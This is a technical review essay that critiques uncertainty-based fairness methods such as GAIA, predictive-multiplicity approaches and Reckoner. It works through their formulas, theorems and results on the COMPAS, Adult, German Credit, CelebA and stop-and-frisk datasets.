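| Weighted loss in the fairness term | 0.321 | 0.036 |

The ambiguous case counts nine times as much as the clear one for accuracy and a ninth as much for fairness. This is the reverse of what Tahir and colleagues intended. They also write that if most cases were highly uncertain, training would lean towards fairness. Under this formula, however, $\beta$ would then be close to 1 for most cases and the fairness term would nearly vanish.

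It may only be a slip in the write-up, but Tahir and colleagues published the same formula in the October 2023 conference proceedings, two months after the preprint version that contains it. They have also released their code, with scripts for running the experiments. The instructions don't mention the weight, so settling the question requires examining the code itself.

If the experiments used the formula as printed, any success GAIA had came from training for accuracy on ambiguous cases and fairness on clear ones, which would count against the hypothesis.

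Swapping $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$ restores the stated aim. With $u_{\min}=1$ and $u_{\max}=0$, the clear case gets an accuracy weight of 0.9 and the ambiguous one 0.1. Using a negative $k$ instead does not achieve this aim. With $k=-1$, the accuracy weights become 10 and 1.11, which is the right order, but the fairness weights become −9 and −0.11. The fairness term takes an absolute value, so the minus signs have no effect and the clear case still dominates that term. Setting $k=0$ gives every case an accuracy weight of 1 and removes the fairness term.

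Even with the weights the right way round, the fairness term can differ between groups when the classifier does equally well on both. If one batch contains the clear case from group A and the ambiguous case from group B, their weighted losses in the fairness term are 0.036 and 0.321, a difference of 0.285. The formula divides each group's sum by the number of people in the group, regardless of their weights, so a group with more ambiguous cases looks worse treated. Training can reduce the difference by improving the predictions for group B, although there is little to improve on ambiguous cases, or by making the predictions for group A worse. Dividing each group's sum by its total weight would remove the difference in this example.

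### The claimed guarantee

Tahir and colleagues write that GAIA theoretically guarantees a better fairness-utility trade-off, and Cheng (2024) repeats the claim in *Demystifying Algorithmic Fairness in an Uncertain World*. The claim rests on two theorems and an argument about confident cases.

One theorem states that accuracy approaches chance as aleatoric uncertainty rises. The proof uses Fano's inequality, which for two classes requires

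$$H(\varepsilon)\ge H(Y\mid X)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the features are known. If 0.9 bits remain, the error rate is at least 0.316, so no classifier can be right more than 68.4% of the time. As printed, the theorem lets the uncertainty go to infinity, which is impossible for an entropy that cannot exceed 1 bit, but with 1 bit as the limit the result is correct.

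The inequality supports the method less than it seems to, because it applies to the true uncertainty and GAIA has only the BNN's estimate, which can be rough. It also gives only an upper limit on accuracy, and an actual classifier may be well below that limit. A classifier that is right on 60% of the ambiguous cases could still gain eight percentage points, and a developer who stopped trying to improve accuracy there would miss that gain.

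The other theorem, the one that matters for fairness, states that the difference in average cross-entropy between two groups is proportional to the average odds difference, so shrinking one shrinks the other. This is false. Suppose the classifier gives every positive case a probability of 0.9 in group A and 0.6 in group B. With the usual threshold of 0.5, it classifies all of them correctly, so the true positive rates are equal. If the negative cases are identical in both groups, the false positive rates are equal too, and the average odds difference is zero. Yet the cross-entropy on positive cases is 0.105 in group A and 0.511 in group B, nearly five times as high.

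The fairness term can also miss a real disparity. If one group's positive cases stay at 0.6, while 80% of the other group's positive cases get a probability of 0.9 and the remaining 20% get 0.12, the average loss is about 0.51 in both groups. The fairness term then has nothing to correct, but the classifier misses a fifth of the positive cases in the second group and none in the first, a gap of 0.20 in true positive rate. The loss also averages positive and negative cases together, so differences between groups can cancel when one group has a low loss on its positive cases and a high loss on its negative cases.

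The proof seems to contain an early error. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' predicted probabilities, sums it over each group's positive cases, divides each sum by the group's size, and subtracts one result from the other. But the ratio already compares the groups, so the subtraction compares them a second time. If everyone in group A has one score and everyone in group B has another, the final expression is zero whenever the groups have equal shares of positive cases, however far apart the scores are.

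Researchers often replace an error rate with a smoother quantity, because a rate changes in jumps and gives training no gradient to follow. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) compares substitutes for the gap in positive predictions (the statistical parity difference) and finds that unbounded ones tend to stray further from the quantity they replace. Cross-entropy is unbounded, so a single extreme case can change which group appears worse off. A positive case given a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9, about as much as 66 positive cases given 0.9.

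Tahir and colleagues argue that accuracy on confident cases converges to 1 by the law of large numbers. The law only implies that an average over many cases approaches its expected value, so a classifier that is confidently wrong about 5% of people will have an accuracy near 0.95 however many people it classifies.

So the theorems don't guarantee a better trade-off. Such a guarantee would also require comparing GAIA with another method, which neither theorem does. The loss might still work well in practice, though experiments are needed to test this. A group on which the classifier makes many errors will usually have a higher cross-entropy, and bringing the two averages closer together will often help that group.

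### Results on tabular data

Tahir and colleagues tested GAIA on Adult and German Credit, with sex as the protected attribute in both. They compared it with seven established methods from AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit:

- Reweighing gives each combination of group and label its own weight before training.
- Learning Fair Representations re-encodes the data so as to hide the protected attribute.
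- Optimized Preprocessing changes features and labels at random, within limits on how much any one person's record may change.
- Adversarial Debiasing trains the classifier against a second model that tries to guess the protected attribute from its predictions.
- MetaFair trains under a fairness constraint and can handle many kinds of them.
- Calibrated Equalized Odds adjusts the predictions of a finished classifier.
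- Reject Option Classification also changes finished predictions, but only those near the decision threshold.

The GAIA paper plots balanced accuracy against two fairness measures, the average odds difference and the gap in true positive rate. It reports that GAIA Pareto-dominated the other method in most comparisons, meaning it was better on one of the two plotted measures and no worse on the other. The results appear only as plots, so it is hard to tell how much better GAIA was.

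Tahir and colleagues also ran the BNN on its own as a classifier, once with each kind of resampling. GAIA was consistently more accurate than the BNN, though the BNN was very slightly fairer. On Adult, the choice between Label Shift and Attribute Label Shift made little difference. On German Credit, Attribute Label Shift gave better accuracy and Label Shift slightly better fairness, which they attribute to the Label Shift models being closer to random guessing.

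The comparison with the BNN comes closest to testing the study's central idea, but it is a weak test because GAIA differs from the BNN in the type of model, the extra input $u$, the weights and the fairness term. A better experiment would keep everything else in GAIA and give every case the same weight, or shuffle the uncertainty values among the cases. If the results stayed the same, the uncertainty would not be contributing to them. Running GAIA with an ordinary classifier's confidence in place of the BNN's estimates would also help.

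Some details of the set-up also make the comparison with the seven baselines harder to interpret. Tahir and colleagues ran the baselines with recommended settings but did not report the values of $u_{\min}$, $u_{\max}$ and $k$ they used for GAIA. They chose the final version of each model by its best running average of accuracy on the training data, which takes no account of fairness and can favour models that have memorised that data.

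GAIA and the BNN also did well on individual fairness, which concerns whether a classifier treats similar people similarly. One measure, the consistency score, compares each person's prediction with those of their nearest neighbours in the data. A classifier can easily score well for the wrong reason, since a lender that refused everybody would be perfectly consistent. Tahir and colleagues also suggest that predictions on ambiguous cases come close to random assignment and so treat individuals equally. But random assignment can give two similar applicants opposite predictions, which they may not consider equal treatment.

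### Results on photographs

On CelebA, the celebrity photographs, Tahir and colleagues compared GAIA with two methods designed for neural networks. FairBatch changes which cases go into each mini-batch during training, and FairMixup adds artificial examples made by blending real ones. They report figures for this comparison, with spreads after the ± sign. The bottom row of the table follows from the two rows above it, by the definition of the average odds difference.

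| | FairBatch | FairMixup | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.562 ± 0.138 | 0.549 ± 0.035 | 0.602 ± 0.065 |
| Average odds difference | 0.047 ± 0.105 | 0.041 ± 0.032 | 0.108 ± 0.068 |
| Gap in true positive rate | 0.035 ± 0.077 | 0.044 ± 0.040 | 0.021 ± 0.018 |
| Gap in false positive rate (derived) | 0.059 | 0.038 | 0.195 |

GAIA has the highest balanced accuracy and the smallest gap in true positive rate. It also has the best score on an index of inequality between individuals (0.079, against 0.086 for FairBatch and 0.260 for FairMixup). Tahir and colleagues describe this as an overall improvement except in average odds difference, but that exception is large. GAIA's gap in false positive rate is about 0.195, more than three times FairBatch's and five times FairMixup's. GAIA would be by far the worst of the three for uses where false positives do the harm.

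They attribute FairMixup's smaller average odds difference to its being close to random guessing, since a classifier that guesses at random has no gap between groups in true or false positive rate. This is reasonable, given FairMixup's balanced accuracy of 0.549. But GAIA's balanced accuracy of 0.602 isn't far from chance either, so its small gap in true positive rate may have the same cause.

The spreads are large. If they are standard deviations over repeated runs, the difference in balanced accuracy between single runs of GAIA and FairBatch would typically vary by about 0.15, while GAIA's lead is only 0.040. Compared with FairMixup, GAIA is better by 0.053 in balanced accuracy, with a variation of 0.074, and worse by 0.067 in average odds difference, with a variation of 0.075. The evidence that GAIA is less fair than FairMixup on this measure is therefore at least as good as the evidence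 that it is more accurate. The write-up doesn't give the number of runs, which is needed to judge whether either difference is real.

### Removing the most uncertain cases

In the filtering test from the first section, Tahir and colleagues measured GAIA's performance on Adult and German Credit as they removed up to about 80% of the cases. Accuracy rose and the gaps shrank, which they call sound empirical evidence for their main hypothesis.

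The gaps were small to begin with, and every value in the plot is below 0.025. German Credit has only 700 good risks. Even if all of them were in the test set, split evenly between the sexes, a gap in true positive rate would have a 95% interval of about ±0.044 when the rate is near 0.90. Changes within a range of 0.025 could therefore easily be noise. Adult is almost fifty times larger, so its trend is more likely to be real.

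A real trend would still leave the hypothesis open. The gap in false negative rate can't be larger than the higher of the two groups' rates, so it must shrink toward zero as the errors disappear. Any score that is good at finding errors will therefore shrink the gap, whether or not the errors are related to group membership.

Suppose that each group has half of its positive cases in the ambiguous part of the data. The classifier misses 15% of these in group A and 30% in group B. In the clear part, it misses 1% in group A and 2% in group B. The overall false negative rates are therefore 8% and 16%, a gap of 8 percentage points. Removing the ambiguous half cuts the gap by seven-eighths, to 1 point, but positive cases in group B are twice as likely to be missed in both parts. One could say that the disparity concentrates among ambiguous cases, since most of the extra errors are there, or that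 it is the same everywhere, since the ratio never changes, and the test gives no basis for choosing between these descriptions.

GAIA is also an odd choice for this test, because its training is supposed to have already equalised the groups on ambiguous cases. If the remaining gap is still concentrated in those cases, the fairness term has not fully equalised them. The hypothesis is about classifiers without such training, so an ordinary logistic regression would have been the natural choice.

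### How much room is there for improvement?

GAIA could beat the seven baselines on tabular data and still add little, if other methods already come close to the best result the data allow. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) worked out this limit in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*. It is the highest accuracy any classifier could reach, given unlimited data and computing power, while keeping the gaps between groups below a chosen tolerance.

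A simple case shows why there is a limit. Two groups are the same size, and each has equal numbers of positive and negative cases. With the available features, a classifier can correctly identify at most 90% of the positives and 90% of the negatives in group A, but only 70% of each in group B. Without a fairness requirement, the best overall accuracy is 0.80, and the groups differ by 0.20 in both true and false positive rate. No method can raise group B to 90%, so the only way to eliminate the gaps is to worsen the predictions for group A until they are also right 70% of the time, which lowers overall accuracy to 0.70. If gaps of up to 0.10 are allowed, the best possible accuracy is 0.75.

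Wang and colleagues call this performance limit set by the data aleatoric discrimination. They call the distance between an actual classifier and the limit epistemic discrimination. A method with an accuracy of 0.72 at a tolerance of 0.10 would be 0.03 below the limit, a gap that a better algorithm could in principle close. The two quantities are named after the two kinds of uncertainty but differ from them. Data can be very ambiguous without a fairness requirement lowering the best achievable accuracy, as long as they are equally ambiguous for both groups.

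Wang and colleagues find the limit for real data by searching over the error rates of each group, of which there are only a few, instead of over every possible classifier. To determine which combinations of rates are attainable, they use a result on statistical experiments that Blackwell published in 1953. It implies that a combination is attainable only if one could produce the predictions by discarding or scrambling some of the information in the features.

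The algorithm starts by allowing every combination and picks the most accurate one within the tolerance. It then finds the condition on attainable rates that this combination violates most, adds that condition, and solves again. The answer approaches the true limit from above. Existing fairness methods give lower bounds, because whatever they achieve is possible. If the two meet, both must be close to the limit.

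On Adult and COMPAS, two existing methods came close to the calculated limit across a range of tolerances. Reduction enforces the fairness requirement during training, and FairProjection adjusts the predictions afterwards. The results were similar on German Credit and HSLS, a survey of American high-school students. Wang and colleagues conclude that new fairness methods for the standard tabular datasets bring diminishing returns.

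This is strong evidence, but it depends on the set-up. They trained and tested on the same complete datasets and treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, which removes the usual problem of learning from a sample. In a dataset of 1,000 people, few will share the same combination of features, so the data will look less ambiguous than they are. For Adult, they used only six features, with age and working hours in bands, and more detailed records might allow a higher limit. For German Credit, they used age as the protected attribute, whereas Tahir and colleagues used sex, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

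*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) reports a similar conclusion from more than 11,000 trained models, across 11 prediction tasks from six datasets. In every case, adjusting the predictions of the most accurate model was enough to reach any of the best trade-offs between accuracy and equal error rates. This approach would be a more demanding comparison for GAIA than the seven baselines, which include neither Reduction nor FairProjection. GAIA's final classifier for tabular data is a logistic regression, and it would have to beat a stronger model whose predictions had been adjusted in this simple way.

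Most of the room for improvement seems to lie in the data. Wang and colleagues randomly erased features from the Adult records, 10% of them for men and 10%, 50% or 70% for women, and replaced the missing values with the most common one. They did the same in COMPAS, erasing more for African-American defendants. As the share of missing values rose for one group, the limit fell, and Reduction's results fell with it. A fairness method could still make the groups' error rates similar, but it would lose much more accuracy. For people whom the data describe badly, better records may therefore help more than a better loss function. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) addresses how to estimate such limits with soft labels, which record probabilities instead of only a yes or a no.

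### Later work on related ideas

Work since GAIA has mostly explored related ideas rather than repeating its experiments. *Dancing in the Shadows* (2024) also uses uncertainty to improve fairness, but it uses uncertainty about the protected attribute, meaning how hard it is to tell a person's group from their other features. In tests on German Credit, Adult and COMPAS, with several types of classifier and a range of uncertainty thresholds, fairness improved by more than accuracy fell. This uncertainty differs from ambiguity about the label, so the result does not directly support GAIA.

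Panero and colleagues cite GAIA among attempts to build uncertainty into fairness, but don't test it. They prefer regression models whose uncertainty estimates a statistician can verify, and contrast these with the BNNs common in this literature. They also point out that to know how likely it is to deploy an unfair model, an organisation needs the uncertainty in the measure of fairness, which a list of uncertain individual predictions doesn't provide. This point applies to GAIA's whole design.

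The paper closest to GAIA is *On the Correlation between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models* (2025). It measures individual fairness by how robust the prediction is for each case, and finds that accuracy consistently declines as robustness does. It then proposes a split much like GAIA's, with a standard model for the robust cases and a fairness-constrained model, perhaps less accurate, for the others. Assigning each case to one model or the other avoids GAIA's problem with the weights, but the paper only suggests this for future research.

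## Criminal-justice data: error gaps where models disagree and where they are confident

COMPAS became the standard test case for unfair classification in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica analysed its scores for 7,214 defendants. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the tool had labelled as high-risk 44.9% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, against 23.5% of the white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28.0% of the Black defendants and 47.7% of the white defendants as low-risk. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, replied that similar proportions of each group reoffended among those labelled high-risk. Both sides were right, because these measures can't all be equal across groups when one group reoffends more often in the records than the other.

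Two later teams trained their own classifiers on these records and examined where the gaps lie. Ali and colleagues separated defendants on whom equally accurate models disagree from those on whom the models agree. Ni, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing*, separated defendants by the model's confidence. Both teams found large gaps where the hypothesis predicts small ones.

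### Searching for models that disagree

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), by Marx, Calmon and Ustun, introduced the term predictive multiplicity for disagreement between equally accurate classifiers. They compare the most accurate classifier with every competitor whose error rate is at most a small amount $\varepsilon$ higher. They then measure the largest share of cases on which any single competitor's predictions differ from the best classifier's, and the share of cases on which at least one competitor's prediction differs.

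On a violent-offence version of COMPAS, with $\varepsilon$ at 1%, 72.9% of African-American defendants could get conflicting predictions from the competing models, compared with 37.2% of white defendants. That result comes from searching for models that disagree. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, instead retrained models on resampled COMPAS data and found almost the same level of agreement for both racial groups.

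Marx and colleagues' search is exact, but it handles only linear classifiers and is very slow. When Ali and colleagues ran its two versions on a synthetic dataset of 10,000 cases, one took 510 minutes and the other took more than 13 days. The approximate versions that Ali and colleagues developed took about five minutes each.

The quicker of Ali and colleagues' two searches uses the signed distance $d(x)$ of a case from a classifier's decision boundary, which is positive on one side and negative on the other. It trains a new classifier $\theta$ to be accurate under the constraint

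$$\frac1N\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\; d_\theta(x_i)\,d_{\text{best}}(x_i)\bigr)\le\gamma$$

The product is positive only if the new classifier and the best one put the case on the same side, so only agreements add to the sum. A smaller $\gamma$ therefore pushes the new classifier to disagree more. Ali and colleagues trained 1,000 classifiers with different values of $\gamma$ and kept those within $\varepsilon$ of the best accuracy on validation data. For a linear classifier, however, they define the distance as $\theta^{\top}x$, so halving all the weights halves the sum without changing any decisions. Training can satisfy the limit partly by shrinking the weights, which may be one reason the search finds few disagreements.

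The more exhaustive search trains one classifier for each training case, forces it to predict differently from the best classifier on that case, and then discards the classifiers that lose too much accuracy. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the quick search put 12% of COMPAS cases in the disagreement region and the exhaustive search put 50% there. When all the models from a quick search agree on a case, a more thorough search may therefore still find one that disagrees.

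A disagreement region can also contain a lot of ambiguous data. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 similarly accurate models from the records of people released from prisons in Catalonia. The models all agreed on nearly 70% of the people in the test set, and the disagreements were mostly close to the decision boundary, where a prediction could easily go either way. The models agreed more than those in many earlier studies, perhaps because Singh and Castillo also required each one to have small group disparities and never to lower a person's predicted risk because of an adverse feature. Ali and colleagues accept that noise causes some of the errors in the disagreement region, so equalising error rates there also affects errors that don't come from model uncertainty.

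### Choosing a model at random

Ali and colleagues want to equalise error rates only in the disagreement region because equalising all errors, as most methods do, can change the outcome of someone whom every good model classifies the same way. Ali's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Designing Fair Decision-Making Systems*, which includes this work, gives the example of a university that judges applicants on grades and extracurricular activities. Two equally accurate classifiers agree on applicants who are good at both or bad at both, but for the rest, one gives more weight to grades and the other to activities. Using only one of them seems unfair to the applicants whom the other would accept. A conventional fair classifier might even reject someone who is good at both to balance the total error rates.

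Their solution is to draw one of the equally accurate classifiers at random for each decision. They choose the probabilities $w_\theta$ to solve

$$\min_w\left|\sum_\theta w_\theta\bigl(\text{Err}_{\text{white}}(\theta)-\text{Err}_{\text{Black}}(\theta)\bigr)\right|,\qquad w_\theta\ge 0,\quad \sum_\theta w_\theta=1$$

Here $\text{Err}$ is either the false positive rate or the false negative rate, measured only on validation cases in the disagreement region. The classifiers are already fixed at this stage, so the gaps are constants and the problem is easy to solve.

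Suppose one classifier has a gap in false positive rate of 0.30 in that region and another has a gap of −0.20. Using the first for 40% of decisions and the second for 60% gives an expected gap of $0.40\times0.30-0.60\times0.20=0$. The gaps can cancel only if some classifiers have a higher false positive rate for one group and some have a higher rate for the other. If all the gaps have the same sign, the best the method can do is always use the classifier whose gap is closest to zero.

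The formula doesn't ensure that most people in the disagreement region get some chance of the favourable outcome, although Ali and colleagues count this as an advantage. Two classifiers are enough to bring the gap to zero, and if the solution uses only two, the outcome is certain for anyone they classify the same way. The random draw can also give two people with identical records different decisions, as Ali and colleagues acknowledge.

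Marx and colleagues suggest settling the disagreements by choosing, among the tied models, the one with the smallest difference in accuracy between groups. Singh and Castillo point out that people often dislike random decisions, and propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces, on the legal principle that the accused should get the benefit of the doubt. Compared with a single scoring model, this rule cut the false positive rate from 43.0% to 27.8% and the largest gap in that rate between groups from 2.5 percentage points to 0.5, while balanced accuracy stayed at about 70%. But it missed many more of the people who did reoffend, raising the false negative rate from 17.0% to 31.1%.

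### The gaps on COMPAS by region

Ali and colleagues used data on 5,287 Black and white defendants, with seven features for each, and averaged their results over five random splits. Each cell of the table gives the gap in false positive rate, then the gap in false negative rate. Each gap is the rate for white defendants minus the rate for Black defendants. A positive prediction means the classifier expects the person to reoffend.

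| Search and classifier | Overall | Models agree | Models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quick search (12% disagree)** | | | |
| Most accurate | −0.19 / 0.33 | −0.23 / 0.41 | 0.08 / −0.20 |
| Conventional fair | 0.02 / 0.03 | −0.09 / 0.18 | 0.83 / −0.92 |
| Random, equal chances | −0.20 / 0.35 | −0.23 / 0.41 | −0.08 / −0.004 |
| Random, chosen chances | −0.20 / 0.35 | −0.23 / 0.41 | −0.08 / −0.02 |
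| **Exhaustive search (50% disagree)** | | | |
| Most accurate | −0.19 / 0.33 | −0.24 / 0.54 | −0.11 / 0.15 |
| Conventional fair | 0.02 / 0.03 | −0.24 / 0.54 | 0.34 / −0.42 |
| Random, equal chances | −0.19 / 0.34 | −0.24 / 0.54 | −0.11 / 0.15 |
| Random, chosen chances | −0.14 / 0.26 | −0.24 / 0.54 | −0.01 / 0.03 |

With the quick search, the most accurate classifier's overall gaps in false positive and false negative rates come entirely from the defendants on whom the models agree. Among those defendants who did not reoffend, it wrongly predicted reoffending 23 percentage points more often for Black defendants. In the disagreement region, both gaps are reversed and slightly reduce the overall gaps. With the exhaustive search, the agreement region contains half of the data. If each group's cases divide evenly between the regions, the agreement region still accounts for about two-thirds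 of the overall gap in false positive rate and more than three-quarters of the gap in false negative rate.

The figures for the disagreement region are imprecise. Each test set held a quarter of the defendants, so the 12% in this region came to about 160 people, or roughly 40 for each combination of race and outcome. The gap between two groups of that size has a standard error of about 0.11 when the rates are near one half. Averaging over five splits reduces the error somewhat, but a gap of 0.08 is still indistinguishable from zero.

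The quick search results also give little support for choosing the probabilities over using equal chances. In the disagreement region, the gap in false positive rate went from 0.08 to −0.08, reversing direction without shrinking. The gap in false negative rate shrank from −0.20 to −0.02, but equal chances did at least as well. The method worked much better with the exhaustive search, where it nearly removed both gaps in the disagreement region and equal chances had no effect. Accuracy stayed at 0.66 throughout. Even with the exhaustive search, overall gaps of −0.14 in false positive rate and 0.26 in false negative rate remained.

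The conventional fair classifier almost eliminated the overall gaps, with an accuracy of 0.66 when it equalised false positive rates and 0.65 when it equalised false negative rates. But the table shows that among non-reoffenders in the quick search's disagreement region, it wrongly predicted reoffending 83 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black ones. This is the best evidence for Ali and colleagues' objection to equalising total errors, because the classifier balanced a gap elsewhere through its errors on people in that region.

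But the exhaustive search weakens another part of their argument. In the region where the search found that good models agree, the fair classifier has exactly the same gaps as the most accurate one, so it probably made the same decisions there. It seems to have balanced the overall rates by changing only decisions on which good models already differed, with almost no loss of accuracy. A developer using COMPAS data therefore doesn't have to accept the overall gap for the sake of accuracy, but does have to decide whether a gap against Black defendants in one half of the data justifies an opposite gap in the other half.

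Cooper and colleagues found much smaller gaps on COMPAS. Their individual logistic regressions had an average false positive rate of 14.7% for non-white defendants and 12.6% for white defendants. They attribute the larger gaps reported elsewhere to training only a few models, but that can't easily explain the gaps here, because Ali and colleagues averaged theirs over five splits and Ni and colleagues found gaps too. The studies compare different groups, and Cooper and colleagues' rates are so far below ProPublica's that they may measure something slightly different.

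### Stop-and-frisk and synthetic data

Ali and colleagues repeated the experiment on records of 5,832 pedestrians whom New York police had stopped. The task is to predict whether the officer found a weapon, with "no weapon" as the positive class. The table gives the gaps in false positive and false negative rates in the same form as before.

| Search and classifier | Accuracy | Overall | Models agree | Models disagree |
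|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Quick search (12% disagree)** | | | | |
| Most accurate | 0.75 | −0.28 / 0.12 | −0.29 / 0.13 | −0.07 / 0.017 |
| Conventional fair | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.07 / −0.15 |
| Random, chosen chances | 0.75 / 0.75 | −0.28 / 0.11 | −0.29 / 0.13 | −0.02 / −0.017 |
| **Exhaustive search (53% disagree)** | | | | |
| Most accurate | 0.75 | −0.28 / 0.12 | −0.24 / 0.17 | −0.25 / 0.07 |
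| Conventional fair | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.04 / 0.02 | −0.06 / 0.12 | 0.15 / −0.08 |
| Random, chosen chances | 0.73 / 0.74 | −0.24 / 0.13 | −0.24 / 0.17 | −0.18 / 0.07 |

With the quick search, nearly all of the disparity is again where the models agree. With the exhaustive search, the gap in false positive rate is about the same size in both regions, and the random choice reduces it only from −0.25 to −0.18. That would happen if most of the available classifiers erred in the same direction. Equalising the total false positive rate lowers accuracy by ten percentage points here, so Ali and colleagues' warning about this loss applies much better to these data than to COMPAS.

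Surprisingly, the classifier predicted "no weapon" for armed pedestrians more often if they were Black, and predicted a weapon for unarmed pedestrians more often if they were white. One possible reason is that officers stopped Black pedestrians on weaker grounds. A smaller share of those stops would then turn up a weapon, and the classifier would learn to predict one less often. If so, the gaps that seem to favour Black pedestrians would be a product of biased policing.

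The method did best on synthetic data, which Ali and colleagues designed so that most of the disparity would fall where models disagree. They placed 9,000 of the 10,000 cases in two large clusters, one mostly positive and one mostly negative, and the rest in four small clusters. Of those 1,000 cases, most from one group were in two of the small clusters, and most from the other group were in the other two. No straight line that separates the two large clusters can also classify all four small ones correctly. Depending on its angle, the line produces false positives mainly in one group and false negatives mainly in the other, or the reverse.

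In the disagreement region from the quick search, the most accurate classifier had gaps of 0.46 in false positive rate and −0.45 in false negative rate. The random choice reduced these to 0.00 and −0.01, while accuracy stayed at 0.89. The overall gaps fell by about half, from 0.13 and −0.14 to 0.07 and −0.07. Equalising total false positive rates in the conventional way lowered accuracy to 0.77. The method can therefore reduce disparity within the disagreement region, but on COMPAS most of the disparity lies outside it.

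### Gaps that grow with confidence

Ni and colleagues used data on 6,150 Black and white defendants from COMPAS and left race out of the features. They trained a logistic regression and divided the test cases into four confidence bands, starting at 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The confidence scores come from a single model and aren't Bayesian, so they don't measure whether another model would disagree.

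When the model's confidence was below 0.6, the largest gap between Black and white defendants in any error rate was 13 percentage points. Above 0.8, the gaps in false positive and false negative rates were 35 to 37 points. The false negative rate, which is the share of reoffenders the model missed, fell from 0.41 in the least confident band to 0.02 in the most confident band for Black defendants, but only from 0.54 to 0.39 for white defendants.

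The direction matches Ali and colleagues' results, as does the size of the gap in false negative rate. The two teams divided the data differently, so the pattern is less likely to be an accident of one team's method. Ni and colleagues also write that the gaps in false positive and false negative rate grew more than those in true negative and true positive rate. That is impossible, because the true negative rate is one minus the false positive rate and the true positive rate is one minus the false negative rate, so the gaps in each pair are always the same size.

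New Adult, a dataset of 49,531 people used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, provides a contrast to COMPAS. With race again as the protected attribute, the false positive rate fell sharply in both groups as confidence rose, and the gap between them stayed small. The gap in false negative rate still grew, so the contrast with COMPAS holds only for false positives.

### Training with a low-confidence model

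Ni and colleagues concluded that a model trained on low-confidence cases could be used to train another model to be fairer, the opposite of GAIA's plan to promote fairness on ambiguous cases. Their method, Reckoner, does not use the protected attribute. It first uses a logistic regression to split the training data at a confidence of 0.6. Two small neural networks then start training, one on the high-confidence part and the other on the low-confidence part.

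After that, Reckoner repeats a cycle:

1. A separate small network produces a vector of values between −1 and 1, which Reckoner adds to the input features. Training adjusts this "learnable noise" so as to keep mainly the information needed for the prediction.
2. The high-confidence network labels the data, and the low-confidence network trains briefly on those labels instead of the recorded ones.
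3. Reckoner moves the high-confidence network's weights towards those of the low-confidence network: $\theta_H\leftarrow\alpha\theta_H+(1-\alpha)\theta_L$.
4. The high-confidence network trains on the recorded labels, and the low-confidence network returns to its starting weights.

The high-confidence network makes the final predictions. Ni and colleagues avoid the recorded labels in the second step because they suspect those labels are biased. But the high-confidence network learned from the same recorded labels, so the labels it produces can pass on the bias.

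The table compares Reckoner with ARL, which gives more weight to high-loss cases, and with a version of Reckoner without the confidence split and the second network. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Average odds difference | Statistical parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **COMPAS** | | | |
| ARL | 65.32 ± 0.70 | 23.01 ± 1.21 | 25.37 ± 1.01 |
| Reckoner | 64.92 ± 0.63 | 17.47 ± 0.87 | 20.72 ± 0.97 |
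| Reckoner without the split | 64.38 ± 0.83 | 17.98 ± 1.34 | 21.18 ± 1.46 |
| **New Adult** | | | |
| ARL | 85.37 ± 1.91 | 11.79 ± 1.77 | 13.05 ± 1.57 |
| Reckoner | 85.35 ± 0.07 | 5.83 ± 0.51 | 9.78 ± 0.17 |
| Reckoner without the split | 85.53 ± 0.13 | 4.82 ± 0.41 | 9.11 ± 0.18 |

Reckoner has the lowest average odds difference of the published methods that Ni and colleagues tested on both datasets. On COMPAS, its average odds difference is 2.84 percentage points lower than the next-best method's. On CelebA, another method was more accurate and had a slightly lower average odds difference.

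The confidence split doesn't seem to explain Reckoner's improvement. Removing it made little difference on COMPAS and improved all three figures on New Adult. Removing only the learnable noise also changed little. Ni and colleagues don't report results with both removed, which would leave an ordinary three-layer network, so the improvement could come from the network or its training settings. They also report only overall gaps for Reckoner, so it is unclear whether the gap among confident predictions shrank.

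### Why confident predictions can have large gaps

Ni and colleagues suggest that biased labels cause the pattern on COMPAS, because a classifier that fits such labels learns the bias and becomes confident in it. But a difference in how often the groups reoffend can produce the same pattern even if the labels are unbiased.

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated for both groups. Of every 100 people in group A with confident predictions, 80 have a predicted risk of 0.85 and 20 have a risk of 0.15, while in group B these numbers are reversed. Of every 100 people in group A with uncertain predictions, 55 have a risk of 0.55 and 45 have a risk of 0.45, and group B is again the reverse. This pattern is natural when one group's risk scores are higher overall, because the groups then look similar near the threshold and differ more at the extremes.

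| False negative rate | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain predictions | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Confident predictions | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

Among the confident predictions, the model misses 3 of the 71 people in group A who reoffend and 12 of the 29 in group B. It misses a larger share in group B because many more people in that group have a low predicted risk. These invented numbers are close to the rates that Ni and colleagues found on COMPAS, even though the predicted probabilities in the example match the actual rates of reoffending. A gap that grows with confidence is therefore weak evidence of biased labels.

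The New Adult results fit this explanation too. If the model confidently predicts low incomes for most people, it makes few false positives in either group but misses high earners more often in the group with fewer confident predictions of high income.

Other features can also reveal a person's race after the developer removes it. Ni and colleagues found that age and previous misconduct had different distributions for Black and white defendants among the confident predictions, about 65% of the test data, but not among the least confident ones. They suspect hidden bias, but a model tends to be most confident about people with extreme values, such as a very long record, and differences between groups are easiest to see among those people.

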